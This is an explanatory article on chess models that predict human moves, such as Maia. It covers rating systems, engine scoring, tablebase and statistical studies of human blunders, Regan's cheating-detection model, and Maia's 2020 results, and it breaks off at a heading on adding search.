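# Chess models that predict human moves, and what they show about human error and risk-taking

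## Ratings, engines and what it means to predict a human move

Most chess programs look for the best move, but a human-like move model predicts the move a person would play, even if it is a bad one. Researchers build these models by training neural networks on games between people, and most use games from Lichess, a free online chess site. The records include every position, every move and the strength of both players, and in recent years also the time left on each clock. Computers have played better than any human since about 2005 (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). A program can therefore check the quality of nearly every decision a person makes at the board, which makes chess unusually well suited to studying human error.

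### Ratings, clocks and the archive

A rating estimates a player's strength from results. The oldest system still in wide use is Elo, which the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses for its official list. A rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings. Under the rules that FIDE (2023) has applied since March 2024, a player rated 100 points above the opponent is expected to score about 0.64 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. With a 200-point lead, the expected score is 0.76. After the game, the player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 20 for most established players. A win therefore adds 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, against someone 200 points stronger, and about 5 against someone 200 points weaker.

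Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. According to Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions*, players start at 1500 with a 95% confidence interval of 500 to 2500, which narrows as they complete games. Each player has a separate rating for each speed of play. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, the median is close to 1500, and Lichess ratings are often higher than FIDE ratings, but the two cannot be compared directly because they use different formulas and player pools. A "1500 player" in a study of Lichess games is therefore an ordinary user of the site, whatever their FIDE rating.

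The speed of a game depends on its time control, the thinking time each player gets. Many games add an increment, a few seconds credited after every move. Lichess estimates a game's duration as the starting time in seconds plus 40 times the increment, so a game of five minutes with a three-second increment counts as 300 + 120 = 420 seconds. Games below 30 seconds are UltraBullet, below three minutes bullet, below eight minutes blitz, below 25 minutes rapid, and the rest classical, so the 420-second game is blitz. Half an hour per player is classical on Lichess but too fast for FIDE's main rating list for tournament games, which requires at least an hour per player.

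Lichess publishes its rated games for anyone to download. By June 2026 the archive held 7,949,495,674 games of standard chess, each with the moves, the result, the time control and both players' ratings. Games from April 2017 on also include clock readings accurate to the second. About 6% of the games include evaluations by the engine Stockfish. Users request these evaluations, so the analysed games are unlikely to be a random sample.

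### How an engine scores a position

An engine such as Stockfish is a program that searches for the strongest move. It tries the legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then the replies to those, and scores the positions at the end of each line. It assumes that each side will choose its best move. Search depth is measured in plies, or half-moves, where one ply is one player's turn. Because the number of lines grows very quickly with depth, Stockfish drops most of them early and searches further along the few that seem important.

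The resulting score is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is how far its score falls below that of the engine's best move. Despite the name, centipawns are now only loosely related to a count of material. Stockfish's developers now scale the score so that 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and zero means an almost certain draw.

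People do not convert advantages like engines, and for them the same loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Lichess therefore translates centipawns into winning chances with a curve fitted to games between players rated 2300. In simplified form it reads:

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

The figure is 50% for a level position, so it behaves like an expected score with draws counted as half. A player who loses 300 centipawns from a level position falls from 50% to about 25%. A player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead and loses the same 300 falls from 97.5% to about 93%, and will probably still win. Many studies therefore define a blunder by lost winning chances. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, for example, built their own table of how often people won from each engine score, and count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points.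 Other studies use different thresholds, so blunder rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

An engine score measures how much a mistake worsens a player's position, but it also shows very little about how hard the mistake was to avoid. Two positions can each have one good move and the same penalty for missing it, even if the good move is an obvious recapture in one and a quiet retreat that hardly anyone would consider in the other.

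### Training on human games

A human-like move model addresses that second matter, if indirectly. Its input is a position and, in most recent versions, the ratings of both players. The network produces a raw score z for each legal move and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(move) = e^(z of that move) / (sum of e^z over all legal moves)

This probability distribution is the model's policy. Training takes positions from real games and adjusts the network to raise the probability it gives to the move the person played. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, which minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p(move played).

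For each recorded game, training raises the played move's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other move's score in proportion to its own p, where p is the probability the model gives that move. Suppose many people of one rating reach the same position, and a share q of them play a certain move. The increases and decreases in that move's score cancel when p = q. Ideally, then, training ends when the model's probabilities match how often people choose each move, regardless of how good the moves are.

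Microsoft's *Project Maia* notes that most positions in human games are unique. The network therefore has to estimate the frequencies by generalising from similar positions, and how well it does so has to be tested.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, also has a network with a policy, but it trains on games it plays against itself. During those games a search explores the continuations, and the network learns to favour the moves the search explored most, so the policy shifts towards moves that win. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one network design both ways. It predicted 57.1% of human moves when trained on human blitz games, and added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength when trained on engine self-play. The two versions differed mainly in their training games and training target.

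### Scoring the predictions

The usual score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. *Chessformer* uses it, as do *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which introduced the model Allie, and *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026). Accuracy is easy to understand but discards most of the policy. If a model gives the played move a 49% probability but ranks it second, it scores zero for that position, the same as a model that gives the move no probability.

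A second score is the average probability that the model gave to the human's move. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, call it expected accuracy, because it is how often the model would match people if it chose each move with the probability it had assigned to it. On a benchmark of blitz games, they measured 56.4% accuracy and 44.1% expected accuracy for Allie. The two scores can move in opposite directions. When Siu and Istead trained their own model further, with clock data and extra prediction targets, its accuracy on that benchmark fell from 55.5% to 54.7% while its expected accuracy rose from 42.2% to 43.8%.

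The third score is the log-likelihood, the average of log p(move played), which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. Papers often report it as perplexity, which is e^(−average log p) when the logarithms are natural. Perplexity is the number of equally likely moves that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. Tang and colleagues report 4.07 for Maia-2, which means its uncertainty was, on average, about the same as in a choice among four equally likely moves.

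All three scores depend on the choice of test positions. Many researchers leave out moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock and the first moves of each game, which players may know by heart. Accuracies from different test sets can differ for that reason alone.

### A position with four moves

An invented example shows the limits of these scores. Suppose a position has four legal moves, A, B, C and D, and players with a certain rating choose them 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time.

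Suppose half the players at a given rating choose move A in a position, and the rest split among three other moves. A model that receives only the position and the rating gets the same input for all of these players, so it must predict the same top move for each of them. Its accuracy in this position is at most 50%, which it reaches by predicting A. Guessing at random can't beat this, because it only averages the four moves' success rates, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. A larger network or more training games can't raise the limit. Over a whole test set, the maximum accuracy is the average, across positions, of the share of players who chose the most popular move.

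A perfect model of this group would still give B 30% and D 5%. The table compares it with two flawed ones.

| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Average probability of the human's move | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 15, 5 (the true shares) | 50% | 36.5% | 3.13 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| 40, 42, 13, 5 | 30% | 34.8% | 3.24 |

The overconfident model in the second row matches the perfect one on accuracy and beats it on average probability, although it is badly wrong about half of the players. Average probability is highest when a model puts all its probability on the most common move. Only perplexity reveals the error, and it does so in general because log-likelihood is highest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. The model in the third row has nearly the right probabilities but puts B slightly ahead of A, so its accuracy drops by 20 percentage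 points while its perplexity is only slightly worse.

The ceiling on accuracy depends on what information the model receives, and more information can raise it. Suppose half of the players in the example are short of time and choose moves A, B, C and D 30%, 50%, 15% and 5% of the time, while the other half have plenty of time and choose them 70%, 10%, 15% and 5% of the time. The overall frequencies are still 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A model that also receives the clock times can predict B for players short of time and A for the rest, which raises its accuracy from 50% to 60%. Information about earlier moves in the game or the player's identity can raise the ceiling in the same way.

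Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting moves from real games, because when a position occurs only once, we can't tell how often players would choose each move. Tang and colleagues put the limit "far below 100%", since even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. An accuracy of 57% may therefore be much closer to the limit than it looks.

### Systematic and random error

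Suppose A in the example is the best move and B is a tempting move that loses a piece. Nobody can tell from the position and rating which players will play B, but about 30 in every 100 will. This error is systematic because information known in advance, here the position and the rating, predicts it. Random error is what remains after all such information has been used, such as a mouse slip that drops a piece on a neighbouring square.

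Predicting the particular wrong move a person will play is stronger evidence that human errors are systematic than showing that people err more often in some positions than in others. A difficult position or a short clock might just produce more errors, spread randomly among the possible moves. A middlegame position may offer 30 legal moves. If 25 of them were blunders and people were equally likely to play each, a forecaster who knew that a blunder was coming would still guess the right one only 4% of the time. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that Maia predicts the exact move in more than 25% of terrible blunders, such as leaving the queen to be taken, without any warning that a blunder is coming.

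The even scatter is a crude baseline because people never seriously consider most bad moves, which is itself a regularity in how they choose. Anderson and colleagues also describe a position in which the error depends on rating. Their models predict that players fall for a tempting pawn move there until they reach a rating of about 1500.

Move-matching normally counts a blunder as predicted only if it was the model's top choice. If the 25% was calculated this way, it leaves out traps like B, which catch many players without being the most popular move. Those blunders appear only in the probabilities the model assigns to other moves. However, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model they tested, including Maia, tended to predict bad moves less well than good ones. Some of that shortfall comes from random error, and some may come from systematic error that a model could predict with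 information about the clock or the player.

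## Measuring human error with solved endgames and statistical models

Engine scores are estimates, so they cannot be used to define a mistake exactly. An engine may score one move half a pawn higher than another even though both lead to the same result with best play, which leaves it unclear whether the lower-scored move is an error. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided this problem by studying only positions that computers have solved completely.

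### Endgames with known answers

With best play by both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Game theorists call this outcome the position's minimax value. Nobody can compute it for most positions, but when few pieces remain, a computer can work backwards from finished positions such as checkmates. It labels the positions one move earlier with their outcomes, then repeats this step until every position has a label. The result is called an endgame tablebase. Anderson and colleagues used one that covers all positions with up to six pieces, counting kings and pawns.

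They count a move as a blunder if it worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. This definition needs no centipawn threshold, but it is coarse, because a move that keeps a draw while giving up every practical chance of winning doesn't count as a blunder. The researchers left out lost positions because no move can make their minimax value worse.

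The researchers took their positions from about 200 million games on the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS), where amateurs play, and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. This gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. Only the FICS records include clock times, and most of those games are very fast. To analyze time, they used games with three minutes per player.

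### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson and colleagues measure a position's difficulty by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A position with 20 legal moves, 15 of them blunders, has a blunder potential of 0.75. This is also how often someone who moved at random would blunder. People do much better than that, and a simple formula roughly describes how much better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. With a blunder potential of β, the player then blunders at this rate:

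blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, the formula gives blunder rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. At 0.9, the rates are about 38% and 8%.

Differences in difficulty outweighed large differences in skill. Among FICS players rated 1200 to 1800, every rating group blundered less at a given blunder potential than the best group did when the potential was 0.2 higher. Top players rated 2700 erred more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Similarly, players rated in the 1500s blundered less with 8 to 12 seconds left than they did with over a minute left in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. The blunder rate rose steeply as the clock approached zero but was nearly flat above about ten seconds.

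The researchers then trained decision trees to predict whether a player would blunder. They used 600,000 decisions from FICS, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a separate test, they held the position fixed, using 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each.

| Information given to the predictor | Accuracy, many positions | Accuracy, same position |
|---|---|---|
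| Blunder potential | 73% | – |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% | – |
| Ratings | 55% | 62% |
| Time left | 53% | 54% |
| Ratings and time left | – | 63% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time left | 75% | – |

In the first test, ratings and clock times did not improve predictions once the predictor had the measures of difficulty. The positions ranged from nearly harmless ones to ones with a single safe move, and that variation outweighed the differences between players. Skill still mattered, since ratings became considerably more useful when everyone faced the same position. Time left remained a weak predictor, perhaps because players made most decisions with more than ten seconds on the clock.

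In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions, with ratings and clock times, and had to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model on a similar task. The participants could examine the board, while the model relied almost entirely on the blunder potential, taken from a tablebase.

Blunder potential does not measure how hard it is to see that a move is bad. Anderson and colleagues partly addressed this by looking one move further ahead. In positions with only one safe move, players blundered more often when a reply that exploited the mistake would have been hard to find. In positions with only one possible blunder, the relationship reversed, and they could not explain why.

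### Positions where stronger players err more

Some six-piece positions occurred thousands of times in the FICS games, so the researchers could plot the blunder rate against rating for a single position. In several of the most frequent positions, the blunder rate stayed flat as ratings rose, and in several others it increased, although one would expect higher-rated players to blunder less.

Deliberate risk-taking cannot explain the study's examples. In each one, the player to move has a forced win and can't do worse than draw, so giving up the win gains nothing. The study leaves the cause open. Stronger players may have learned a rule that works in most similar endgames but fails in these, while weaker players don't know the rule and so don't make the mistake of following it. If so, these errors would be systematic and would come from knowledge rather than a lack of it. Testing this would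 require looking at which wrong moves the stronger players chose.

### Regan's model of move choice

Tablebases cover only the last stage of a game, and many games never reach it. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has spent more than a decade on a statistical model that works in ordinary positions. It uses engine scores to estimate the probability of every legal move instead of the overall chance of a blunder.

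Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, set out the basic version. An engine first scores all the legal moves. For each move, the model takes δ, the gap in pawns between its score and the best move's score, after shrinking gaps in positions where one side is well ahead. It then computes

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

Here s and c describe the player, and this c is unrelated to the one in the blunder formula. The best move has δ = 0 and therefore y = 1, and worse moves have smaller values of y. Each move's probability is a power of the best move's probability:

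p(move) = p(best)^(1/y)

The computer finds the value of p(best) that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Regan and Haworth also tried dividing each y by the total, but the powers matched human play more closely.

They call s the player's sensitivity. A player with a lower s distinguishes better between moves of nearly equal value, because small gaps count for more. They call c the player's consistency, which mainly governs how well the player avoids large errors. The table applies their fitted values to an invented position with three legal moves, one best and the others worse by δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5.

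| Player's rating | s | c | Best move | 0.1 worse | 0.5 worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 68% | 31% | 1% |

The two players choose the slightly inferior move about equally often. The stronger player's advantage comes almost entirely from avoiding the worst move.

Regan and Haworth fitted s and c to tournament games between players of nearly equal rating, at each hundred-point mark from 1600 to 2700. They used the engine Rybka 3 and left out each player's first eight moves and any position in which one side led by more than three pawns. The fitted model predicted that players rated 2700 would play the engine's first choice 56.2% of the time, and they did so 56.3% of the time. For players rated 1600, the predicted rate was 44.0% and the actual rate was 42.9%. The fitted values of s and c for a given rating hardly changed between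 the late 1970s and the late 2000s, which they took as evidence against the popular belief that ratings had inflated.

The formula always makes the best move the most likely one, whatever the player's rating, as Regan acknowledges in *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017). With the fitted values, it also always makes a stronger player less likely to choose an inferior move. But in some endgames, stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones. Many of these endgames would fall outside the model's range because one side is too far ahead, but nothing suggests that this pattern occurs only in endgames.

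### Detecting cheating

The model's main practical use is to find players who secretly get help from an engine. An investigator takes s and c from the player's rating and computes, for each position, the probability that an honest player would choose the engine's first move. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches. The z-score is the difference between the actual and expected numbers, divided by the standard deviation.

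Suppose a player faces 400 positions, each with a 50% chance of a match. The expected number of matches is 200, and if the choices are independent, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. A player with 235 matches has a z-score of 3.5. In practice a player's consecutive choices are related, often because they belong to one plan, so Regan corrects for this. He also computes z-scores for the average size of the player's errors.

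An honest player gets a z-score of 3.54 or more about once in 5,000 times, but the chance that a player with such a score cheated also depends on how common cheating is. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess*, Regan (2024) estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in face-to-face chess. Among 10,000 players, one would expect one or two cheats and about two honest players with scores that high. Even if every cheat reached 3.54, a high score alone would put the chance of guilt between a third and a half. Regan estimates that between one in 200 and one in 50 players cheat online, so the same calculation gives a chance of guilt of at least 96%.

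For this purpose, the model mainly has to predict how often players choose the same move as the engine, averaged over many positions. It can do that well and still be wrong about individual moves.

### Larger errors in unequal positions

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) examined 726,120 positions from 10,317 tournament games and found that the average error per move grew almost in proportion to the size of either side's advantage. Four different engines showed the same pattern, which Regan has connected with the psychology of judgement. In *Daniel Kahneman, 1934–2024* (2024), he reports that players rated near 2200 made an average error of 0.1 pawns in level positions, 0.2 pawns when they were 1.1 pawns ahead, and 0.3 pawns when they were 1.1 pawns behind. Players rated near 1400 and near 2600 showed similar straight-line patterns.

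Regan suggests that people perceive differences in value relative to the total at stake. He compares this with an example from behavioural economics, in which people say they would cross town to save $10 on a $20 radio but not on a $1,000 television. Similarly, a fifth of a pawn might seem important in a level position but trivial to a player who is two pawns ahead.

A rival explanation, that players sensibly take more risk when less is at stake, can account for only part of this pattern. Winning chances change fastest around equality, so giving up a given fraction of a pawn reduces them less when a player is well ahead or behind. But on the curve that Regan and colleagues fitted to their games, a small error lowers expected score only about a sixth less at 1.1 pawns than at equality, while the average error doubles or triples. Converted with the same curve, Regan's three average errors are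 losses of roughly 1.9, 3.3 and 4.5 percentage points of expected score. The conversion is approximate, because the curve and the averages come from different players and versions of Stockfish, but the errors clearly remain unequal when measured as lost chances.

Regan and colleagues tested the rival explanation in another way. When a player is rated 150 points above the opponent, the curve of expected scores shifts by about one pawn on Stockfish's scale. If people adjusted their risks to the slope of that curve, their errors should be smallest when they are about a pawn behind a weaker opponent or a pawn ahead of a stronger one. Instead, errors were smallest at an engine score of zero, whatever the opponent's rating. This is evidence against the idea that players calculate risk so precisely, but the pattern could equally come from the engine's scores, which are centred on zero no matter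 who is playing.

There is good evidence that engines distort measured error rates when their evaluations are near zero. In *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016), Regan studied 1.15 million positions and defined a blunder as a move that loses at least 1.5 pawns. Players blundered less than half as often when the engine put them a tiny fraction of a pawn ahead as when it put them behind by the same amount. Among players rated 2600 and above, the difference was sixfold. Feelings about being ahead or behind seem unlikely to cause such a jump, especially in the strongest players. Regan suggests that many complicated positions contain a line in which both sides must repeat moves, which engines score as exactly 0.00. A player who makes a mistake from just above zero often ends up in one of these draws, so the engine records only a small error, but these draws don't limit the recorded error when a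 player starts at zero or below.

Unequal positions may also be harder to play. Attacks and sacrifices produce both large advantages and large swings in score, and Regan notes that engine scores vary more in such positions. In games between engines, errors also grew with the advantage, but only about half as steeply, and they stayed nearly flat for the side that was ahead. This suggests that part of the pattern is specific to people, but engines also reach different positions from people, so a better test would give both the same positions.

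### Professionals and a limited engine

Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners ran such a test in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020). They collected 106,391 moves by players rated at least 2500 from slow tournament games played between 2014 and 2017, leaving out each player's first fifteen moves. For every position, they also generated a move with Stockfish 8, weakened by limiting its search to a depth of 12. At that depth it plays at about 2700, the level of a strong grandmaster. They then evaluated both moves with the same engine at a depth of 21, where its estimated rating is 3150.

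The human's move and the limited engine's move were equally good in 60% of cases. In the rest, the human's move was either better or worse, and the researchers call both outcomes deviations. They then estimated how the circumstances of a move changed the probability of each outcome, comparing moves by the same player in the same game. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last row comes from a separate estimate that also included thinking time.

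| Circumstance | Human does better | Human does worse |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 pawns ahead, compared with roughly level | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| More than 0.5 pawns behind, compared with roughly level | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| One more hour left on the clock | +3.9 | −2.5 |
| Ten more moves already played | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Ten more seconds for the strong engine to analyse the position | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| One more minute spent on the move | +0.7 | +1.5 |

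The two changes of 0.1 are too small to distinguish from zero. Otherwise, players did better when they had more time, and in longer games they made fewer moves that beat the engine, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. The professionals' results varied more in positions that took the strong engine longer to analyse, but were hardly worse overall.

Regan's players made their largest errors when behind, but these professionals, when behind, did better than the limited engine more often and worse less often. When Strittmatter and colleagues instead measured the size of the differences in pawns, on a scale that compresses large values, professionals did worse relative to the engine both when ahead and when behind, and the effect was larger when they were ahead. So people do seem to lose more value in unequal positions than a limited engine does in the same positions. The especially large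 errors Regan found in players who were behind may be due more to the positions or to the engine's scoring.

Even this comparison does not show that the players misjudged the values. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that a player who is ahead may choose a simpler, safer move that an engine scores slightly lower. That can be a good decision against a human opponent. The comparison also assumes that the same things make a position hard for a person and for an engine searching to depth 12, which may not be true.

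In the paper's estimates, each extra minute of thought raised the probability of deviating from the benchmark by 2.2 percentage points, although the abstract says that faster decisions deviate more often. About two thirds of the increase came from moves worse than the engine's. Anderson and colleagues likewise found that amateurs in three-minute games blundered more often on moves they spent longer over, even in the same position. People think longer when they are unsure, so neither result shows that thinking makes moves worse. Later work on clock-aware models examined thinking time in 12 million games.

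### Why one wrong move attracts people and another does not

All three approaches measure how often people err or how serious their errors are, but they explain little about which wrong move a person will choose. Blunder potential treats all the blunders in a position alike. Strittmatter and colleagues compare the quality of the human's move with that of the engine's, so a human whose mistake differs from the engine's but is equally bad counts as matching it. Regan's model gives each move a probability, but the only information its basic version uses about a move is its engine score.

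A model that receives only engine scores can't distinguish between moves with the same score, even when players strongly prefer one. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* gives an example from a well-known opening position, where Stockfish scored a rook move and a knight move for Black each 0.18 pawns below the best move. Before a small adjustment for ties, Regan's basic model gave each a probability of 8.7%. In 911 recorded games, 94 players chose the rook move and nobody chose the knight move. Players often know such openings by heart, which explains some of the difference.

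Regan and his student Tamal Biswas looked for the missing information in how a move's score changes as the engine searches deeper. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan's account of this work, describes a trap from the 2008 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik captured a pawn against Viswanathan Anand, and Stockfish rated the capture favorably at search depths 9 to 14. At depth 15 it found the refutation, which Kramnik had also missed, and he lost the game. Across many games, stronger players' mistakes took a deeper search to expose than weaker players' mistakes did.

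Regan then added a term that makes a move more likely if it looks good in a shallow search and less likely if its strength appears only later. The model could then rank a tempting mistake above the best move, and it sometimes correctly predicted that a player would fall for a trap. On 26,450 positions from games between players rated about 2050, it matched the overall frequencies of first-choice, second-choice and lower-ranked moves five to ten times as closely as before. But it gave a probability of almost zero to the rook move that 94 people had played. Regan compares this to timing runners with stopped watches. If the times on the watches happen to be spread like the runners' real times, the overall results look right even though no runner was timed. His 2024 version keeps the term but tightly limits its size.

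An engine that stops its search early may still rate a move highly for reasons unrelated to what a person notices on the board. McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead built Maia, which learns from people's moves rather than engine scores.

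## Maia, 2020: nine networks trained to play like nine levels of player

Maia is a set of nine neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in one narrow range of ratings. Chess sites had long weakened engines for ordinary players to play against, usually by limiting how far ahead the engines search. Such an engine may win and lose about as often as a person with a given rating, but nobody had measured whether it also chooses the same moves. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Aligning Superhuman AI and Human Behavior* that it mostly does not, and built Maia to match human moves more often.

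### Building the networks

The researchers started from the code of Leela Chess Zero and kept its general network design. A position enters the network as a stack of 8 × 8 grids, each marking one kind of information, such as the squares that hold White's pawns. The input also covers the previous 12 half-moves. The grids then pass through six blocks of two convolutional layers each. A convolutional layer computes new values for each square from the values on nearby squares, so after several layers the values for one square can reflect pieces on the other side of the board. Maia's layers compute 64 values per square. A much larger network, with 24 blocks and 320 values per square, was only slightly more accurate and needed far more computation.

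The network has two outputs, the policy and an estimate of the chance that the player to move will win. Training adjusts both together, with equal weight.

The researchers trained the networks on Lichess games played before December 2019. They sorted the games into bands of 100 rating points, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and kept only games in which both players were in the same band. Each band supplied 12 million games, with equal numbers from 2017, 2018 and 2019. Leela needs the same number of games to progress from random moves to superhuman play. The researchers trained one network per band on about 410 million positions, in 400,000 steps of 1,024 positions each.

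The Maia 1500 network predicts the moves of 1500-rated players only because it trained on their games. None of Maia's networks receives a rating as input. Both players in the training games had similar ratings, so the data contain no examples of how people play against much stronger or weaker opponents.

To predict a move, the researchers run the network once on the position and take the most probable legal move. They do not search through possible continuations or use the estimate of winning chances.

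### The moves left out

The researchers removed three kinds of moves that they expected to distort the results:

- **Very fast games.** They left out bullet and faster games, which they describe as giving each player a minute or less. In these games, players often care more about not running out of time than about the quality of their moves.
- **Moves made with little time left.** They wanted to avoid situations in which players move at random. In the training games, they cut everything after either player first had less than 30 seconds left. In the test games, they dropped each move for which the player had less than 30 seconds.
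- **Openings.** They dropped the first ten half-moves of every test game, because players know many openings by heart. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* gives this as ten moves by each player, but the paper specifies ten half-moves, or five by each player.

The test games all came from December 2019, after the last training games. The researchers drew 10,000 games from each of the nine bands, which left about 500,000 positions per band after filtering.

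### Maia against the engines

The researchers ran every Maia network on all nine test sets, along with 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth from 1 to 15, and eight versions of Leela saved at different stages of its training. The table shows the highest accuracy that some of these models reached on any test set, and the ratings of the players in that set. The numbers after Leela's name are its developers' internal ratings, which are not comparable to Lichess ratings.

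| Model | Highest accuracy | Players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200s |
| Maia 1300 | 51.8% | 1400s |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700s |
| Maia 1700 | 52.7% | 1800s |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900s |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100s |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100s |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400s |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900s |
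| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900s |

In their announcement on Lichess, Anderson and colleagues say that Maia predicted up to 53% of human moves, Leela around 43% and Stockfish around 38%. The engines' figures depend heavily on the version, but the worst result for any Maia network, 46% when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, equalled the best result for any engine. On a later test set of blitz games, Monroe and colleagues report 51.6% for whichever 2020 network was closest to the player's rating and 57.1% for their newer Maia-3.

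Limiting Stockfish's search depth made it weaker but did not make it play more like weaker players. Every version matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones, and for players at almost every level, the best predictor was one of the strongest versions. Depth 1 matched more moves than depth 5, so accuracy did not fall steadily as the search became shallower. Leela's versions varied much more in accuracy than Stockfish's, but each one did about equally well across the whole range of players. Leela 2700, for example, matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

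### Why each network's best level matters

Unlike the engines, each Maia network was most accurate for players rated near the level it had trained on, and its accuracy fell for players further away in either direction. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in tests of the networks on the games of 400 individual players.

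Maia 1100 was considerably better at predicting 1100-rated players than 1900-rated ones, so some of the moves it predicts must be moves that weaker players choose more often than stronger players do. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) points out that weaker players might instead have played good moves mixed with random blunders, and blundered more often than stronger players. In that case, the most common move among 1100-rated players would usually still have been the good one, and a network trained on their games would have learned to predict good moves. It would then have been most accurate for the strongest players, who play good moves most often.

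The networks usually predicted moves most accurately for players one band above the band they were trained on. The paper offers no explanation, but stronger players may be somewhat easier to predict in general. If so, the accuracy gained from their predictability could outweigh the accuracy lost from the slight mismatch with the training band.

The rating level a network was trained on changes its prediction in only a minority of positions. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of the test positions, and networks two bands apart agreed in up to 79%. On the games of 1100-rated players, Maia 1100 was right over 50% of the time and Maia 1900 was right 46% of the time. This gap of more than four percentage points comes entirely from positions where the two networks disagreed. If they disagreed on about 35% of these positions too, Maia 1100's lead where they disagreed was at least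 11 points. Most of what the networks learned about human play applies to players at every level from 1100 to 1900.

However, weaker players might prefer different moves than stronger players do, but ones that are just as good. To find out whether the networks predict errors, the researchers also had to consider how good the moves were.

### Accuracy by the quality of the move

McIlroy-Young and colleagues scored each move with Stockfish at depth 15, then converted the scores into winning chances using their table of how often people won from each score. They measured a move's quality by how much lower the player's winning chances were after it than after the best move.

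All the models predicted good moves more often than bad ones. Microsoft Research reports that Maia's highest accuracy on the best moves was above 60%. Accuracy fell as the moves got worse, but it stayed around 25% even for the most serious blunders, far higher than if players made errors at random. This is the study's most direct evidence that many human errors are systematic.

The comparison with Leela strengthens this evidence. A strong engine can't match many human blunders because it rarely blunders, but the early versions of Leela play badly and make many mistakes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that every Maia network was almost always more accurate than every version of Leela at every level of move quality, including blunders. Weak play alone therefore isn't enough to predict human mistakes, and Maia must have learned something about which mistakes people make.

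The tempting pawn move mentioned earlier shows how a mistake can be the usual move at one level and not at another. White can push a pawn to b6, attacking Black's queen, but the queen can then capture a pawn on c5, and most of White's large advantage disappears. The correct move is to capture on a6 with the same pawn, which opens lines on that side of the board. The networks for ratings from 1100 to 1400 predict the push, and those from 1500 to 1900 predict the capture on a6. This is one position, chosen as an illustration.

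The 25% figure is the share of actual blunders that Maia predicted exactly. It leaves out the cases in which Maia predicted a blunder and the person played a better move. A network that predicted tempting mistakes in every position would score well on blunders and badly on good moves. Maia is too accurate on good moves to be doing that, but the results do not show how often people make the blunders it predicts.

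To check whether Maia's advantage came mainly from obvious moves, the researchers grouped positions by the gap in winning chances between the best move and the second-best. When the gap is large, there is only one good move, often a simple one such as recapturing a piece. All models did better in these positions, but Maia's lead over Leela stayed roughly the same whether the gap was large or small.

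### What happened when the researchers added search

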